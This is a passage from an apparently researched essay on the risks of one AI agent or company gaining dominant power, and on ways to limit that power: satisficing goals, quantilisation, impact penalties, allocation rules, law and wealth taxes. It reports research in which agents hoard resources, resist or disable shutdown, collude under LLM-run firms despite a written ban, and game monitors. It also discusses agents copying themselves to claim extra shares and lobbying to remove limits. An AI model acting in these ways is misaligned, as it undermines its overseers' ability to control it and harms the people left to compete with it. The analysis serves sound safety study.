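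The share of wealth held by the richest 1% was the best predictor, though only slightly better than other measures. Schechtl (2025) found a similar pattern within the United States, where a state's score for democratic performance tended to fall when its wealth inequality rose. The association was strongest for the shares held by the richest 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Wealth concentration at the top is closer to the case of a single dominant owner than income inequality is, but still far from it.

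Rau and Stokes suggest that inequality makes politics more polarised and lowers trust in institutions, so voters become more willing to accept a leader who attacks those institutions. If they are right, the inequality created by a dominant company's wealth could help concentrate political power in the hands of a president who promises to deal with the company.

### Inequality and civil war

Fearon and Laitin (2003) found little support for the common view that civil wars break out where ethnic or political grievances are strongest. They and other researchers of that period also found no link between civil war and income inequality, as measured by the Gini coefficient.

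One explanation is that they measured the wrong kind of inequality, because individuals don't fight civil wars on their own. Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch, in *Square Pegs in Round Holes*, used data on wars from 1960 to 2005 to compare inequality among individuals with inequality between ethnic groups. The Gini coefficient again had no detectable effect on civil war overall, although it did go with a somewhat higher risk of wars that were not about ethnicity. Differences between groups mattered more:

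- Moving from almost no political discrimination to a very high level raised the yearly risk of an ethnic war over control of the government from under 0.3% to 1.3%.
- If a country's poorest ethnic group had half the average income, the odds of civil war were about 38% higher than in a country with no such gap. This estimate shrinks considerably without a few extreme cases, including Russia and Argentina.

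Buhaug and colleagues then used data up to 1999 to predict which countries would have a new civil war in the next decade. The model with their group measures missed most of the 26 wars but correctly predicted 8, compared with 4 for the model with the older measures, with about the same number of false alarms. (They give the success rate as 44%, but 8 out of 26 is 31%.)

Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011), in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, tracked ethnic groups from 1991 to 2005. In their main estimates, the odds of entering a civil war were about 2.3 times as high for a group with half or twice the national average income as for a group at the average, and 3.2 times as high for a group excluded from political power as for one that was included. The estimates rest on only 42 outbreaks of war, and the researchers inferred each group's wealth from where it lived.

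A dominant agent would create a huge gap between itself and everyone else, but the people who lost out would not be a group in this sense. They would speak different languages, live under different governments and often distrust one another, so they might find it harder to organise than the Kurds or the Chechens did. Organising would be easier if the losses fell on one region or nation, as they might if one country outgrew the rest.

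Trouble could also come from ambitious people who had lost their careers. Structural-demographic theory holds that societies become unstable when they have a surplus of people seeking elite positions. *The structural-demographic theory revisited* reports no evidence that such a surplus predicted instability in the United States in recent decades. It attributes the rise in the theory's index of political stress to inequality, which it traces mainly to technological change.

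The Gini coefficient becomes unreliable when one agent owns a large part of the economy. Suppose a single owner takes half of all American income and everyone else's income halves. If the owner counts as a person, the coefficient rises from 0.384 to about 0.69, and the probability of democratic erosion in Rau and Stokes's model rises from 8.4% to roughly 40%. If an AI system keeps the money and statisticians count only people, neither figure changes. A coefficient of 0.69 is also higher than that of any democracy in the data, so neither prediction is very reliable.

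### Fighting before the balance shifts

All these studies are about how the losers react to inequality that already exists. A rival who expects inequality may act before it arises. This is an example of a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because the side that will grow stronger can't bind itself to keep it. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon set out this logic for wars between states.

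Suppose two sides are dividing resources worth 100 now and 400 later. The weaker side (the rival) has a 0.5 chance of winning a war today but only a 0.2 chance later, because the other side is growing faster. The winner takes everything from then on, and each side loses 10 if they fight.

If the rival fights now, it can expect

0.5 × (100 + 400) − 10 = 240.

If it waits, the rising side can give it at most the whole 100 now. Later, the rising side needs to offer only as much as the rival could expect from fighting then, which is

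0.2 × 400 − 10 = 70.

Waiting is therefore worth at most 170 to the rival, so it prefers to fight. Yet both sides would do better if they split everything equally without a war, because each would get 250. The rising side would gladly promise this today, but the rival knows that when the time came to hand over 200, the rising side would have to hand over only 70 to keep the peace.

More generally, let p be the rival's chance of winning now, q its chance later, P the value of the resources now and L their value later. If a war costs the same at either time and the rival could still credibly threaten one later, no deal is possible when

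(p − q)L > (1 − p)P.

With chances of 0.5 and 0.2, this happens whenever the future is worth more than about 1.7 times the present. If the rival's chance fell only to 0.45, waiting would be worth up to 270, and the rising side could keep the peace by handing over 70 now. So the speed of the shift matters as much as its direction. Growth that compressed decades of change into a year would leave much less time for this kind of transfer.

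The result changes if war is so destructive that each side would lose more than 150 by fighting. The rival would then accept a deal now. But it could not credibly threaten to fight later, because it could expect to win only 80, less than it would lose. The rising side could therefore eventually leave it with nothing. Nuclear weapons might likewise prevent a war over AI without protecting the weaker side's share.

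The historical evidence is mixed. Fear of Russia's growing strength was one reason some German leaders were willing to risk war in 1914, though historians disagree about how much it mattered. But the United States overtook Britain around 1900 without a war between them. The United States also didn't attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from 1945 to 1949, although some people urged it to. A state may hold back because it trusts the rising power, dislikes the idea of starting a war, or misjudges how fast the balance of power is shifting.

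The same problem can arise without armies. A government might seize or break up a fast-growing AI company early because it expects to depend on the company too much later, even if the company sincerely promises not to abuse that dependence. The owners of an AI system have a similar reason to switch it off while they still can. An AI system might one day be able to make more credible promises than a state can, if others could inspect its goals and lock them in place, which nobody can yet do reliably.

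### Coalitions against the leader

Rivals who can't win alone may join forces, like the three with 20% each that together outweighed a leader with 40%, but they have to do so before the leader's share reaches 50%. By the share equation from earlier, a leader whose annual growth rate is 10 percentage points higher than its rivals' goes from 40% to 50% in about four years. If the gap is 100 points, it takes about five months, which is hardly enough time to negotiate an alliance.

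Each member would also prefer the others to do the fighting. The leader needs to buy off only one of the three, because that would give the leader's camp 60% and leave the other two with 40%.

European states eventually defeated revolutionary and Napoleonic France, but it took them seven coalitions and more than twenty years. In ancient China, the state of Qin faced six rivals that repeatedly failed to hold their alliances together, and by 221 BC it had conquered them all. Coalitions may not form against a leader that is far enough ahead. The political scientist William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that the United States was so powerful after the Cold War that other states had little to gain from opposing it, and that this made international politics more peaceful than a contest among equals.

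### When one power keeps the peace

Wohlforth's argument belongs to an old tradition. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a common power to restrain them would live in a state of war, even if most of them wanted peace, because each would fear attack and have a reason to strike first. A sovereign strong enough to punish anyone could end this by making agreements binding.

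In the numerical example, a third party that could force the rising side to hand over the promised 200 would remove the reason for war. Bostrom similarly argues that a singleton, which has one decision-maker at the top, could solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that many independent powers might never solve.

The economic version of this idea is called hegemonic stability theory. The historian Charles Kindleberger argued in 1973 that the Great Depression became so deep partly because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was not yet willing to. Suppose that keeping a trade route safe costs 30 and brings the world 100 in benefits, divided by each state's share of trade. A leader with 40% of trade gains 40, so it will pay the full cost itself. If ten states have 10% each, each gains only 10, so none will pay alone. Robert Keohane replied in *After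 Hegemony* (1984) that states can keep cooperating through shared institutions after the leader declines. The theory is hard to test because the modern world has had only two such leaders, Britain and the United States.

Data on civil wars weakly support the idea that clear dominance reduces fighting. In one model by Cederman and colleagues, the risk of war was highest when an excluded group made up about 37% of the combined population of that group and the groups in power. The odds of war for such a group were about twice those for a group with 5%. Small groups have little chance of winning, and very large ones may get concessions without fighting. But this pattern disappeared when the researchers extended the data back to 1946, and a group's population is a crude measure of its power.

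Dominance may make generosity easier. Drago and Laine worry that a state that paid its citizens a basic income from AI profits could fall behind one that spent the money on more AI. A single dominant agent would have no competitor to fall behind, so it would be free to be kind, but equally free to be cruel.

The main weakness of Hobbes's solution is that a sovereign can enforce agreements among its subjects, but nobody can enforce an agreement between the subjects and the sovereign. John Locke objected that people who accepted such a ruler would be protecting themselves from polecats and foxes by submitting to a lion. Drago and Laine similarly argue that if a single actor dominates through AI, nobody can correct the situation if that actor is corrupt or a later transfer of power goes wrong. Suppose each new ruler has a 95% chance of being decent and a bad one can never be removed. The chance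 of having had no bad ruler is about 60% after ten rulers and 36% after twenty. An AI system might avoid the risk of succession by never being replaced, but any fault in its goals would then last as long as it did.

The rising side and its rival could therefore end up in one of three situations. They could fight during the shift, when the rival still has a good chance of winning. They could reach the later period peacefully, with the rival receiving 70 out of 400. Or they could reach it peacefully with the rival receiving nothing, if war has become too destructive. Either peaceful outcome could be very stable, but the rival might be miserable in it. Equatorial Guinea's government stayed in power for decades while most of its people remained poor.

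The third possibility is that the stronger side does hand over the 200 every year, because something outside its control forces it to. Norway's government has far more force than any of its citizens, yet they can vote it out and take it to court. A rival can most easily obtain such limits while its chance of winning is still 0.5, because the rising side then has to take the threat of a fight seriously.

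## Limits on what an agent wants, receives and may hold

To stop one agent from gathering too many resources, people can limit the goal they give it, its share of a common supply, or the amount it may own. Limits on goals suit AI systems best, because developers choose what to train them for. Nobody can simply rewrite the goals of a state or a large company, so limits on those agents have to come from outside.

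### Goals that can be satisfied

The forecaster with a fixed target of 40 bought 16 units of computing power and stopped. Its designers could write that goal as min(quality, 40), so that quality above 40 adds nothing. The main objection to such a cap is that an agent that has reached its target may still hoard resources as insurance. The forecaster with a noon deadline, for example, had a reason to keep adding spare machines to make sure it finished on time.

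Suppose the forecaster must keep quality at 40 for ten years, and each year there is a 2% chance that a fire or a cancelled lease takes away its 16 units. Its chance of lasting ten years is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. If it keeps a spare set at another site and replaces any lost set at the end of the year, that chance rises to 99.6%. The agent now has a reason to double its holdings, even though it has no use for better forecasts. If the most likely threat is that people will switch it off, it has the same kind of reason to resist them.

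Putting a price on resources limits this kind of hoarding, as it did with the spare machines. Designers could instead tell the agent to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. Two sets would then be enough, but the agent would have no reason to prefer two to two hundred, because both would meet the threshold.

A limited reward can also fail in training. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), small learning agents had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a grid. They earned extra reward for relieving three "needs" that grew over time. This extra reward equalled the level of need at the start of an episode minus the level at the end, so it could not exceed 0.75 per episode.

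Metoyer then gave the agents an action that reset their needs to zero. They learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action and in 2 of 80 with it. On every layout checked, an agent could get more reward by solving the task, even with one or two resets, than by any behaviour that left the task unsolved. Yet the agents with the reset action behaved almost at random. With a penalty of 0.1 for each reset, they learned the task in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 they learned it in only 3 of 20.

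These agents were far simpler than language models and failed by doing too little, so the experiment is not evidence that limited goals lead to hoarding. It does show that what an ideal agent would do with a reward is a poor guide to what a trained one will do.

### Choosing from the better ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilisation in a paper for a 2016 workshop. It is a way to make an agent try fairly hard without going to extremes. The designer starts with a base distribution γ, which might give the probability that a human would take each action. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks from these at random:

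Q(a) = γ(a)/q if action a is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise.

(An action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left over.)

An agent that picks at random from the top fraction q of human actions is at most 1/q times as likely as the human to take any given action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the agent's expected harm is therefore at most 10 times the human's if it picks from the top 10%, and at most 100 times if it picks from the top 1%. If one human plan in a million would seize a region's power supply, an agent that picks from the top 10% would choose such a plan at most once in 100,000 decisions on average. A maximiser would choose it every time if it had the highest score.

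This protection depends on the base distribution, γ. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* includes quantilisers in its analysis, and the earlier example of two doors, with one state behind the left door and two behind the right, shows why. If γ gives each state the same probability, a quantiliser goes right two thirds of the time, averaged over the possible goals, as an optimal agent does. If γ comes from a cautious human who goes right once in a hundred times, a quantiliser that picks from the top 10% goes right at most one time in ten.

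Taylor also found that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games, which matters for accumulation. Suppose a human manager adds 5% to the company's computing power in one year out of ten, and expanding always scores best. A quantiliser that picks from the top 10% of actions each year will expand every year. After 50 years the company will have 11.5 times its original computing power, compared with typically about 1.3 times under the human manager. The designer could avoid this by applying the rule once, to whole 50-year plans, since a human would almost never expand 50 times in a row. But nobody has a reliable distribution of 50-year human plans to use as γ.

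Another objection is that an agent with modest aims might build a maximiser to achieve them. MIRI's answer is that a quantiliser will avoid this if building a maximiser is very unusual under its base distribution, γ. That answer weakens as companies hand more decisions to optimising software, because delegation then becomes ordinary behaviour. Ambitious companies already accumulate resources routinely, so a quantiliser that used their behaviour as its base would accumulate them too.

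*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more general argument for keeping agents close to ordinary behaviour. It proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable agent with a wrongly specified goal causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an astronomical amount of information about what they want. If the designers limit the agent's capabilities enough, even a goal specified with little information can improve on present performance.

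The closest tests on current models use a related method, in which a system generates many candidates and an imperfect scoring model helps choose among them. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the true quality of the answers rises and then falls as this selection gets stronger, and that softer selection, which favours high-scoring candidates less strongly, reduces the damage. In *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot controller chose among 75 candidate actions. The controller completed tasks safely 43.8% of the time without selection, and moderately soft selection raised this by about 8 to 9 percentage points. Very soft selection lost most of that gain, and no single setting was best on every measure. Soft selection helped only modestly in these tests, none of which involved agents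 that could accumulate anything.

### Penalties for gaining power

Designers can also penalise an agent for changing what it is able to do. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent its real task and a set of auxiliary goals, which may be random. The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ is how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal i from then on, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

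Suppose the forecaster could score 10 on each of three auxiliary goals if it waited, or 14 on each if it bought more chips. Buying would raise the total from 30 to 42, a relative change of 0.4. Multiplying this by λ, which was 0.67 in most of the tests, gives a penalty of 0.27, so the forecaster buys the chips only if they add more than that to its reward.

The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that prevents its own shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to this.

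In tests on small grids, agents with as few as five random auxiliary goals could finish their tasks without side effects such as getting a crate permanently stuck in a corner. But if λ was above 1, the agents never finished, because finishing ended the episode and their ability to pursue any auxiliary goal.

The version that learned by trial and error also failed a test in which it could disable its off-switch. The penalty compares acting now with waiting one step, so it is small here, because an agent that waits can still disable the switch at the next step. In Turner and colleagues' example, the agent's only auxiliary goal is to stay on. With their usual discount factor of 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 before scaling, but it would be 250 if disabling the switch were compared with being shut down. They suggest using a model to look further ahead.

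Even with looking ahead, an agent may still be able to reduce its penalty by accumulating slowly, because the formula divides by the agent's current abilities. If these are proportional to its number of chips, going from 10 chips to 100 in one purchase incurs a penalty of 9λ. Growing by 1% at a time takes about 231 purchases, each with a penalty of 0.01λ, for a total of 2.3λ.

Measuring from the agent's starting point would remove that discount, but it would also penalise the agent for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If the penalty instead compared the world with what it would have been had the agent never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from disposal could collect its reward and then throw the vase away to cancel the penalty.

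Impact measures are also difficult to apply to real economies, because they require observing the state of the world. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) concludes that this requirement restricts them to relatively simple settings such as grids.

Results from language models so far suggest that penalties can reduce the harm agents do, but also make agents less helpful to one another. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do one another favours that might damage an absent team's work. A penalty for harmful favours reduced the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic reports of the errors a favour had caused seemed to help agents find safer ways to grant it.

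Instructions alone did less to reduce power-seeking in text games. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) compared four versions of an agent, with and without a statement urging good behaviour. Their power scores ranged only from 96.8 to 101.0, but the underlying model was small and old.

Penalties are also hard to evaluate when the behaviour they target is rare. In tests by Azarm and colleagues, agents tried to acquire resources in 0.87% of tasks. To show reliably that a penalty had halved this rate, a researcher would need about 5,400 tasks with the penalty and as many without it, almost four times the number in those tests.

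### Sharing out processors and memory

When several agents share a computing cluster, its operator can limit what each receives without knowing their goals. In 2011, Ali Ghodsi and colleagues proposed a rule for this called dominant resource fairness. A user's dominant resource is the one it needs the largest fraction of, and the rule equalises users' shares of their dominant resources.

Suppose a cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of Ann's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so memory is her dominant resource. Each of Ben's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, or 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so his is processors. If Ann runs x tasks and Ben runs y, equal dominant shares require

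2x/9 = y/3, so y = 2x/3.

The processors run out when x + 3y = 9, which gives x = 3 and y = 2. Ann holds 12 GB of memory and Ben holds 6 processors, so each has two thirds of the resource they need most. The remaining 4 GB of memory is unused because neither can run another task without another processor. If the operator had given each of them half of everything, Ann could have run only 2.25 tasks and Ben 1.5 (counting parts of tasks).

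Lying about needs doesn't help an agent. If Ann claims that each task needs 8 GB, the rule gives her enough for only 1.8 tasks, because each task now counts twice as much towards her dominant share. The rule also doesn't let agents build up a stock of resources, since an agent that does well today has no larger claim tomorrow. But it requires an operator that controls the whole cluster, and it can't stop an agent from buying a second cluster elsewhere.

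### Auctions with equal budgets

A market can respond to how much people want things, but it normally gives more to those with more money. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which their AI agents would use to bid for computing power, data and priority in queues.

The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose test of fairness is that nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own. Suppose the forecaster and the drug designer have 100 credits each, and the auction offers 100 hours of computing and 100 units of data. The forecaster spends 80 credits on computing and 20 on data, while the designer spends 30 and 70. Together they spend 110 credits on computing and 90 on data, so computing costs 1.1 credits an hour and data costs 0.9 credits a unit. The forecaster gets about 73 hours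 and 22 units, and the designer gets about 27 hours and 78 units. Neither should envy the other, because each could have bought the other's bundle at those prices with the same 100 credits.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets don't make agents equal. A more capable agent may bid more cleverly or do more with what it wins, and people without an agent may get nothing. They also note that the special currency will need to be exchangeable to some extent for ordinary money, and that regulators would have to watch this exchange. If the forecaster could buy other users' credits for dollars, the budgets would soon be as unequal as the users' wealth.

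If credits expire and everyone receives new ones each month, an agent can't build on an earlier lead within the auction. If agents can keep unspent credits, one that saves a year's worth could buy most of a month's supply at once.

### One agent with many names

Any rule that gives each agent a share rewards an agent for pretending to be several. If an operator divides a supply equally among ten agents and one of them registers k identities, that agent receives k/(k + 9) of the total. It receives 53% with ten identities and 91% with 91.

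Dominant resource fairness has the same weakness. If Ann registers twice, she can run about 4.2 tasks in total instead of 3, and Ben's allowance falls from 2 tasks to 1.4. With ten identities she can run 4.4, close to the 4.5 she could run alone. The AI agents in this case need no special skill to do this, because making a copy is easy and each copy does real work.

Tomašev and colleagues propose tying some allocations to proof of personhood, a credential that shows an account belongs to a unique human. The BrightID system relies on people vouching for others they know, while Worldcoin scans the iris. Proof of personhood would stop a program from inventing a thousand users, but the program could still pay a thousand real people to register and hand over their credits.

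Financial regulators deal with the problem by looking for common control. American limits on commodity trading generally apply to the combined holdings of all the accounts that one person controls or owns at least 10% of. Regulators can trace ownership through company records, but copies of an AI system could share a goal without sharing an owner. The rule would then have to count agents by their goals, as Arbel and colleagues recommend, but nobody can yet identify those goals reliably.

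*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu et al., 2026) suggests that if the agents of well-resourced users kept taking scarce places, such as appointment slots, platforms could respond with caps or priority queues. It also warns that agents may find ways around the rules.

### What the law limits

As of December 2026, the law restricts some ways of becoming dominant but rarely limits size itself.

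| Limit | Does it exist in law? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Position limits | Yes, for many commodity contracts | Goods a trader owns outright |
| Caps on computing power | No general cap in the United States or the European Union | Nearly all accumulation of chips |
| Merger control | Yes | Growth without buying rivals |
| Break-up | Yes, usually only after unlawful conduct | Dominance reached by efficiency |

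Position limits restrict how many futures contracts one trader may hold. The New York exchange imposed them during the Hunt brothers' silver corner. American federal limits cover futures on 25 commodities, including silver. In the month of delivery, a trader may generally hold contracts for no more than a quarter of the estimated deliverable supply. Companies that use futures to hedge business risks can get exemptions. These rules would not apply to an AI developer that bought chips and ran them.

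The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, and imposes extra duties, such as testing and reporting. It doesn't cap how much computing power a developer may use or how many chips it may buy. A closer precedent for a cap is an American rule of January 2025 that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could import. The next administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, shortly before companies were due to comply.

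A cap on ownership would also need a clear definition of what it covers. Epoch AI estimates that Google already owns close to a quarter of the world's AI computing power, so a cap at that level would leave it little room to increase its share. The same cap would not restrict OpenAI, which rents most of the computing power it uses, unless it also covered leases. If only one country adopted the cap, a company could build its next data centre in another.

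Merger control applies to companies that grow by buying other companies. The 2023 guidelines from American agencies presume a merger is harmful if it raises the Herfindahl index by more than 0.01 and leaves it above 0.18. (The agencies multiply these numbers by 10,000.) Suppose ten companies each hold 10% of a market and one starts buying the others. The first purchase raises the index from 0.10 to 0.12, and the second raises it to 0.16. The third gives the buyer 40% of the market and raises the index to 0.22, so the agencies would presume harm unless the buyer could rebut it. But if the same company reached 55% by buying new chips from manufacturers and serving its customers well, there would be no merger to review, even though the index would be 0.325.

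### Dominance through efficiency alone

American law forbids monopolisation, which requires more than having a monopoly. In 1966 the Supreme Court distinguished wilfully acquiring or maintaining monopoly power from growth through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". An efficiency-seeking company that simply makes better forecasts therefore does not break this law, whatever its market share.

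Building capacity ahead of rivals is harder to judge. In 1945 an appeals court ruled against the aluminium producer Alcoa, partly because it had repeatedly expanded before competitors could enter the market. Later decisions were more lenient. In 1980 the Federal Trade Commission dismissed a complaint against DuPont, which had a cheaper way of making a white pigment and planned enough new capacity to capture most of the growth in demand. A company that used efficient AI to justify buying more chips than anyone else would probably rely on the DuPont decision.

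European Union law forbids the abuse of a dominant position, but dominance alone isn't an abuse. Dominant companies have a special responsibility not to harm competition, and charging unfairly high prices can count as an abuse. American law generally allows a lawful monopolist to charge any price. The EU's Digital Markets Act regulates how very large platforms behave without requiring proof of abuse, but it doesn't limit how big they may become.

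Courts have ordered companies to be broken up, as with Standard Oil in 1911. Britain goes further than most countries, because its competition authority can order a company to sell assets when a market works badly, even if nobody has broken the law. It used this power in 2009 to make the airport operator BAA sell Stansted and one of its large Scottish airports. A similar law could apply to an agent that had become dominant through efficiency alone.

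The procedure may still be too slow. The American government sued AT&T in 1974, and the company split up in 1984. An agent that starts with a quarter of a market and grows 10 percentage points a year faster than everyone else needs 11 years to reach half, so a ten-year case could finish in time. If the agent grows 100 percentage points a year faster, it reaches half in about 13 months.

### Written rules and enforced rules

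An agent may also ignore a limit if doing so has no consequences. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Institutional AI* with two simulated firms run by language models. In each round, the firms chose how much of each of two products to make. Both could profit by dividing the market so that each dominated one product.

The experiment compared firms under no rules, firms with a written ban on collusion in their instructions, and firms under a monitoring program that issued warnings and fines. The fines rose from 35% of a round's profit to 75% and then 100%, and the program could suspend a firm that persisted. Each condition was run 90 times.

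| Rules | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Written ban only | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Monitoring and fines | 5.6% | 24.4% |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. In the office jobs described earlier, by contrast, a reminder to report obstacles greatly reduced shortcuts. Agents may be less likely to stop breaking rules when doing so benefits them round after round, although the two experiments also used different models and tasks.

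Monitoring helped in all six combinations of models. However, the program checked for concentration and specialisation, the same measures Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used to grade collusion, so the firms might have learned to make their output look competitive without competing much harder. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines accounted for some of that. The enforcer also saw every decision, and the firms had no way to lobby it.

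### Where the advantage goes next

Critics of caps object that an agent with too few chips will spend its money on something else, such as data, better algorithms or influence over the people who write the rules. How much this helps the agent depends on how well those things replace chips.

Suppose a leader has $100 and its rival $20, and both can buy computing power C and data D at $1 a unit. A regulator then caps each of them at 10 units of computing power. The table shows how many times better the leader's product is than the rival's.

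| Quality of the product | No cap | Cap on computing power | Cap on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| C + D (data fully replaces computing) | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| √(C × D) (data partly replaces it) | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| The smaller of C and D (no replacement) | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The objection is entirely right in the top row and wrong in the bottom row. In the middle row, the advantage moves but also shrinks. A cap on a single resource is therefore worth having if the resource is hard to replace, but can be nearly useless otherwise.

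Defenders of caps reply that limits must cover every way an advantage can turn into power. Some of these can be regulated. In September 2025, for example, an American judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share some of its search data with competitors, which reduces its data advantage without imposing a cap.

Algorithms are harder to limit than chips because regulators cannot count them as they can count chips. For the forecaster, a method that doubles the quality of its forecasts has the same effect as quadrupling its chips. A lead in methods may not last as long as a lead in chips, because rivals can often copy a method more cheaply than they can build a data centre. A cap on chips that pushed the leader towards algorithms could therefore still shorten its lead, unless the leader kept its methods secret.

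Influence over the rules is the most serious channel, because the leader can use it to remove the limits on all the others. Suppose a cap costs the leader $1 billion a year and saves 100 million customers $20 each. The customers gain twice as much as the leader loses, but the leader would pay up to $1 billion a year to have the cap removed, while no customer would spend more than $20 to keep it. In the example above, capping both resources leaves the leader with $80 of its $100, and lobbying may be the most profitable thing it can still buy. Limits on political spending would help, but officials can also come to depend on a company's services even if it gives them no money.

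## Taxing and sharing what a dominant agent accumulates

A government can repeatedly tax what a dominant agent accumulates and share the revenue with everyone else, without changing the agent's goals or methods. How well this works depends mainly on how the tax rate compares with how much faster the agent's resources grow than everyone else's.

### How much tax it takes

Suppose the leader's resources grow faster than everyone else's by a gap d. The government taxes the resources of all n agents at a flat yearly rate t and divides the revenue equally among them. The leader's share s then changes at the rate

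ds/dt = d × s(1 − s) − t × (s − 1/n).

The first term is the gain in share from faster growth. The second is the leader's net payment, since it pays t × s and gets t/n back. If there are many agents, it gets almost nothing back, and its share settles at

s = 1 − t/d.

The table shows where the leader ends up with a growth gap of 10 percentage points.

| Yearly tax | Final share among ten agents | Final share among a million |
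|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 82% | 80% |
| 5% | 59% | 50% |
| 10% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 17% | 0.0002% |

The leader's final share doesn't depend on its starting share. With a million agents and a 5% tax, a leader that starts with 90% falls to 50%, and one that starts with 10% rises towards 50%. The tax also slows the leader's growth, so going from 10% to 40% takes about 55 years, compared with 18 without the tax.

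Even these rates are far above what governments charge. Norway, one of the few countries that tax personal wealth every year, has a top rate of about 1%. If the gap were 100 points, the government would need a rate of 50% just to hold the leader at half.

The government also has to redistribute the revenue. If it taxed everyone at the same rate and spent the revenue itself, all agents would grow more slowly, but the gap between their growth rates would stay the same and the leader would still end up with everything. If recipients save only half of what they get, the leader's share settles at 1 − t/(2d), so a 5% tax leaves it with 75% instead of 50%. Human households usually spend more of a windfall than the AI agents in the simulated town did. People who spend the money on rent are still better off, even if the leader's share hardly falls.

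### A threshold in the yard-sale model

In the basic yard-sale model, where luck alone concentrates wealth, any flat tax shared out equally, however low, stops any one agent from keeping a noticeable share of the total in a large population. Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition*, show that if wealth also improves an agent's odds, a tax has to reach a certain threshold to prevent this. Their extended model has two rates:

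- **Redistribution (τ)** moves every agent's wealth towards the average. An agent above the average loses a fraction τ of the difference per unit of time, and an agent below it gains the same fraction.
- **Wealth-attained advantage (ζ)** tilts the coin towards the richer party, in proportion to how much richer it is. Cheaper loans are a real-world example.

If ζ is no larger than τ, no agent keeps a noticeable share of the total in a large population. If ζ is larger, the richest agent, whom they call the oligarch, ends up with

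c = 1 − τ/ζ.

For example, suppose each trade stakes 10% of the poorer party's wealth, and a party that is richer by twice the average fortune wins 55% of the time. The threshold is then a tax of about 0.5% of wealth per round of trading. At 0.25% the oligarch ends up with half of all wealth, and at 0.45% it ends up with a tenth.

Physicists call this a phase transition, a change in a system's overall character when some condition crosses a threshold. A heated magnet weakens steadily until it loses its magnetism at a critical temperature. Similarly, the oligarch's share is zero below the threshold and rises smoothly above it, with a sharp bend at the threshold. In a 2007 version by Cristian Moukarzel and colleagues, the richer party had the same edge however small the difference in wealth, and the oligarch's share jumped straight to 100%.

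The oligarch's share also follows a familiar path over time. Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and Wang (2016), in *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange*, derived the equation

dc/dt = c × [ζ(1 − c) − τ],

which is the share equation for many agents, with ζ in place of d and τ in place of t. The match isn't obvious in advance, because one leader wins bets and the other grows faster. For small numbers the two differ a little. With ten agents and a tax at half the advantage, an approximation by Vazquez Von Bibow and Perotti gives the oligarch 59.5%, compared with 58.5% from the share equation.

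In the derivation, τ is the rate that the richest agent pays. A tax on that agent alone would therefore prevent an oligarch just as well as a tax on everyone. If only the richest agent could use a loophole, the tax would fail even if everyone else paid a high rate.

Real wealth data seem to lie near the threshold. *The Affine Wealth Model* (2016) extends the model to people in debt and places the United States above the threshold in all ten surveys from 1989 to 2016. A simpler fit for 2013 attributed 8.33% of the country's wealth to a vanishingly small group, which implies redistribution at about 92% of the advantage. Polk and Boghosian's *The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails Near Wealth Condensation Criticality* (2020) fits data from fourteen European countries. Redistribution ranged from 83% to 111% of the advantage and exceeded it only in the Netherlands.

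These close fits are weaker evidence than they seem, because each uses three adjustable numbers to match one smooth curve, and nobody measured either rate directly. Boghosian and colleagues say the model needs to include production and consumption before anyone uses it for policy. The share equation includes growth but assumes that taxes don't affect it. Both models assume that every agent pays its taxes in full and that nobody can change the tax rate.

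### Letting an AI system set the taxes

Taxpayers change their behaviour to pay less tax. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) simulated this by letting taxpayers and a tax planner learn to respond to each other through trial and error. Four or ten agents gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for money, and some agents earned more per house than others. The planner set income tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years and shared the revenue equally among the agents.

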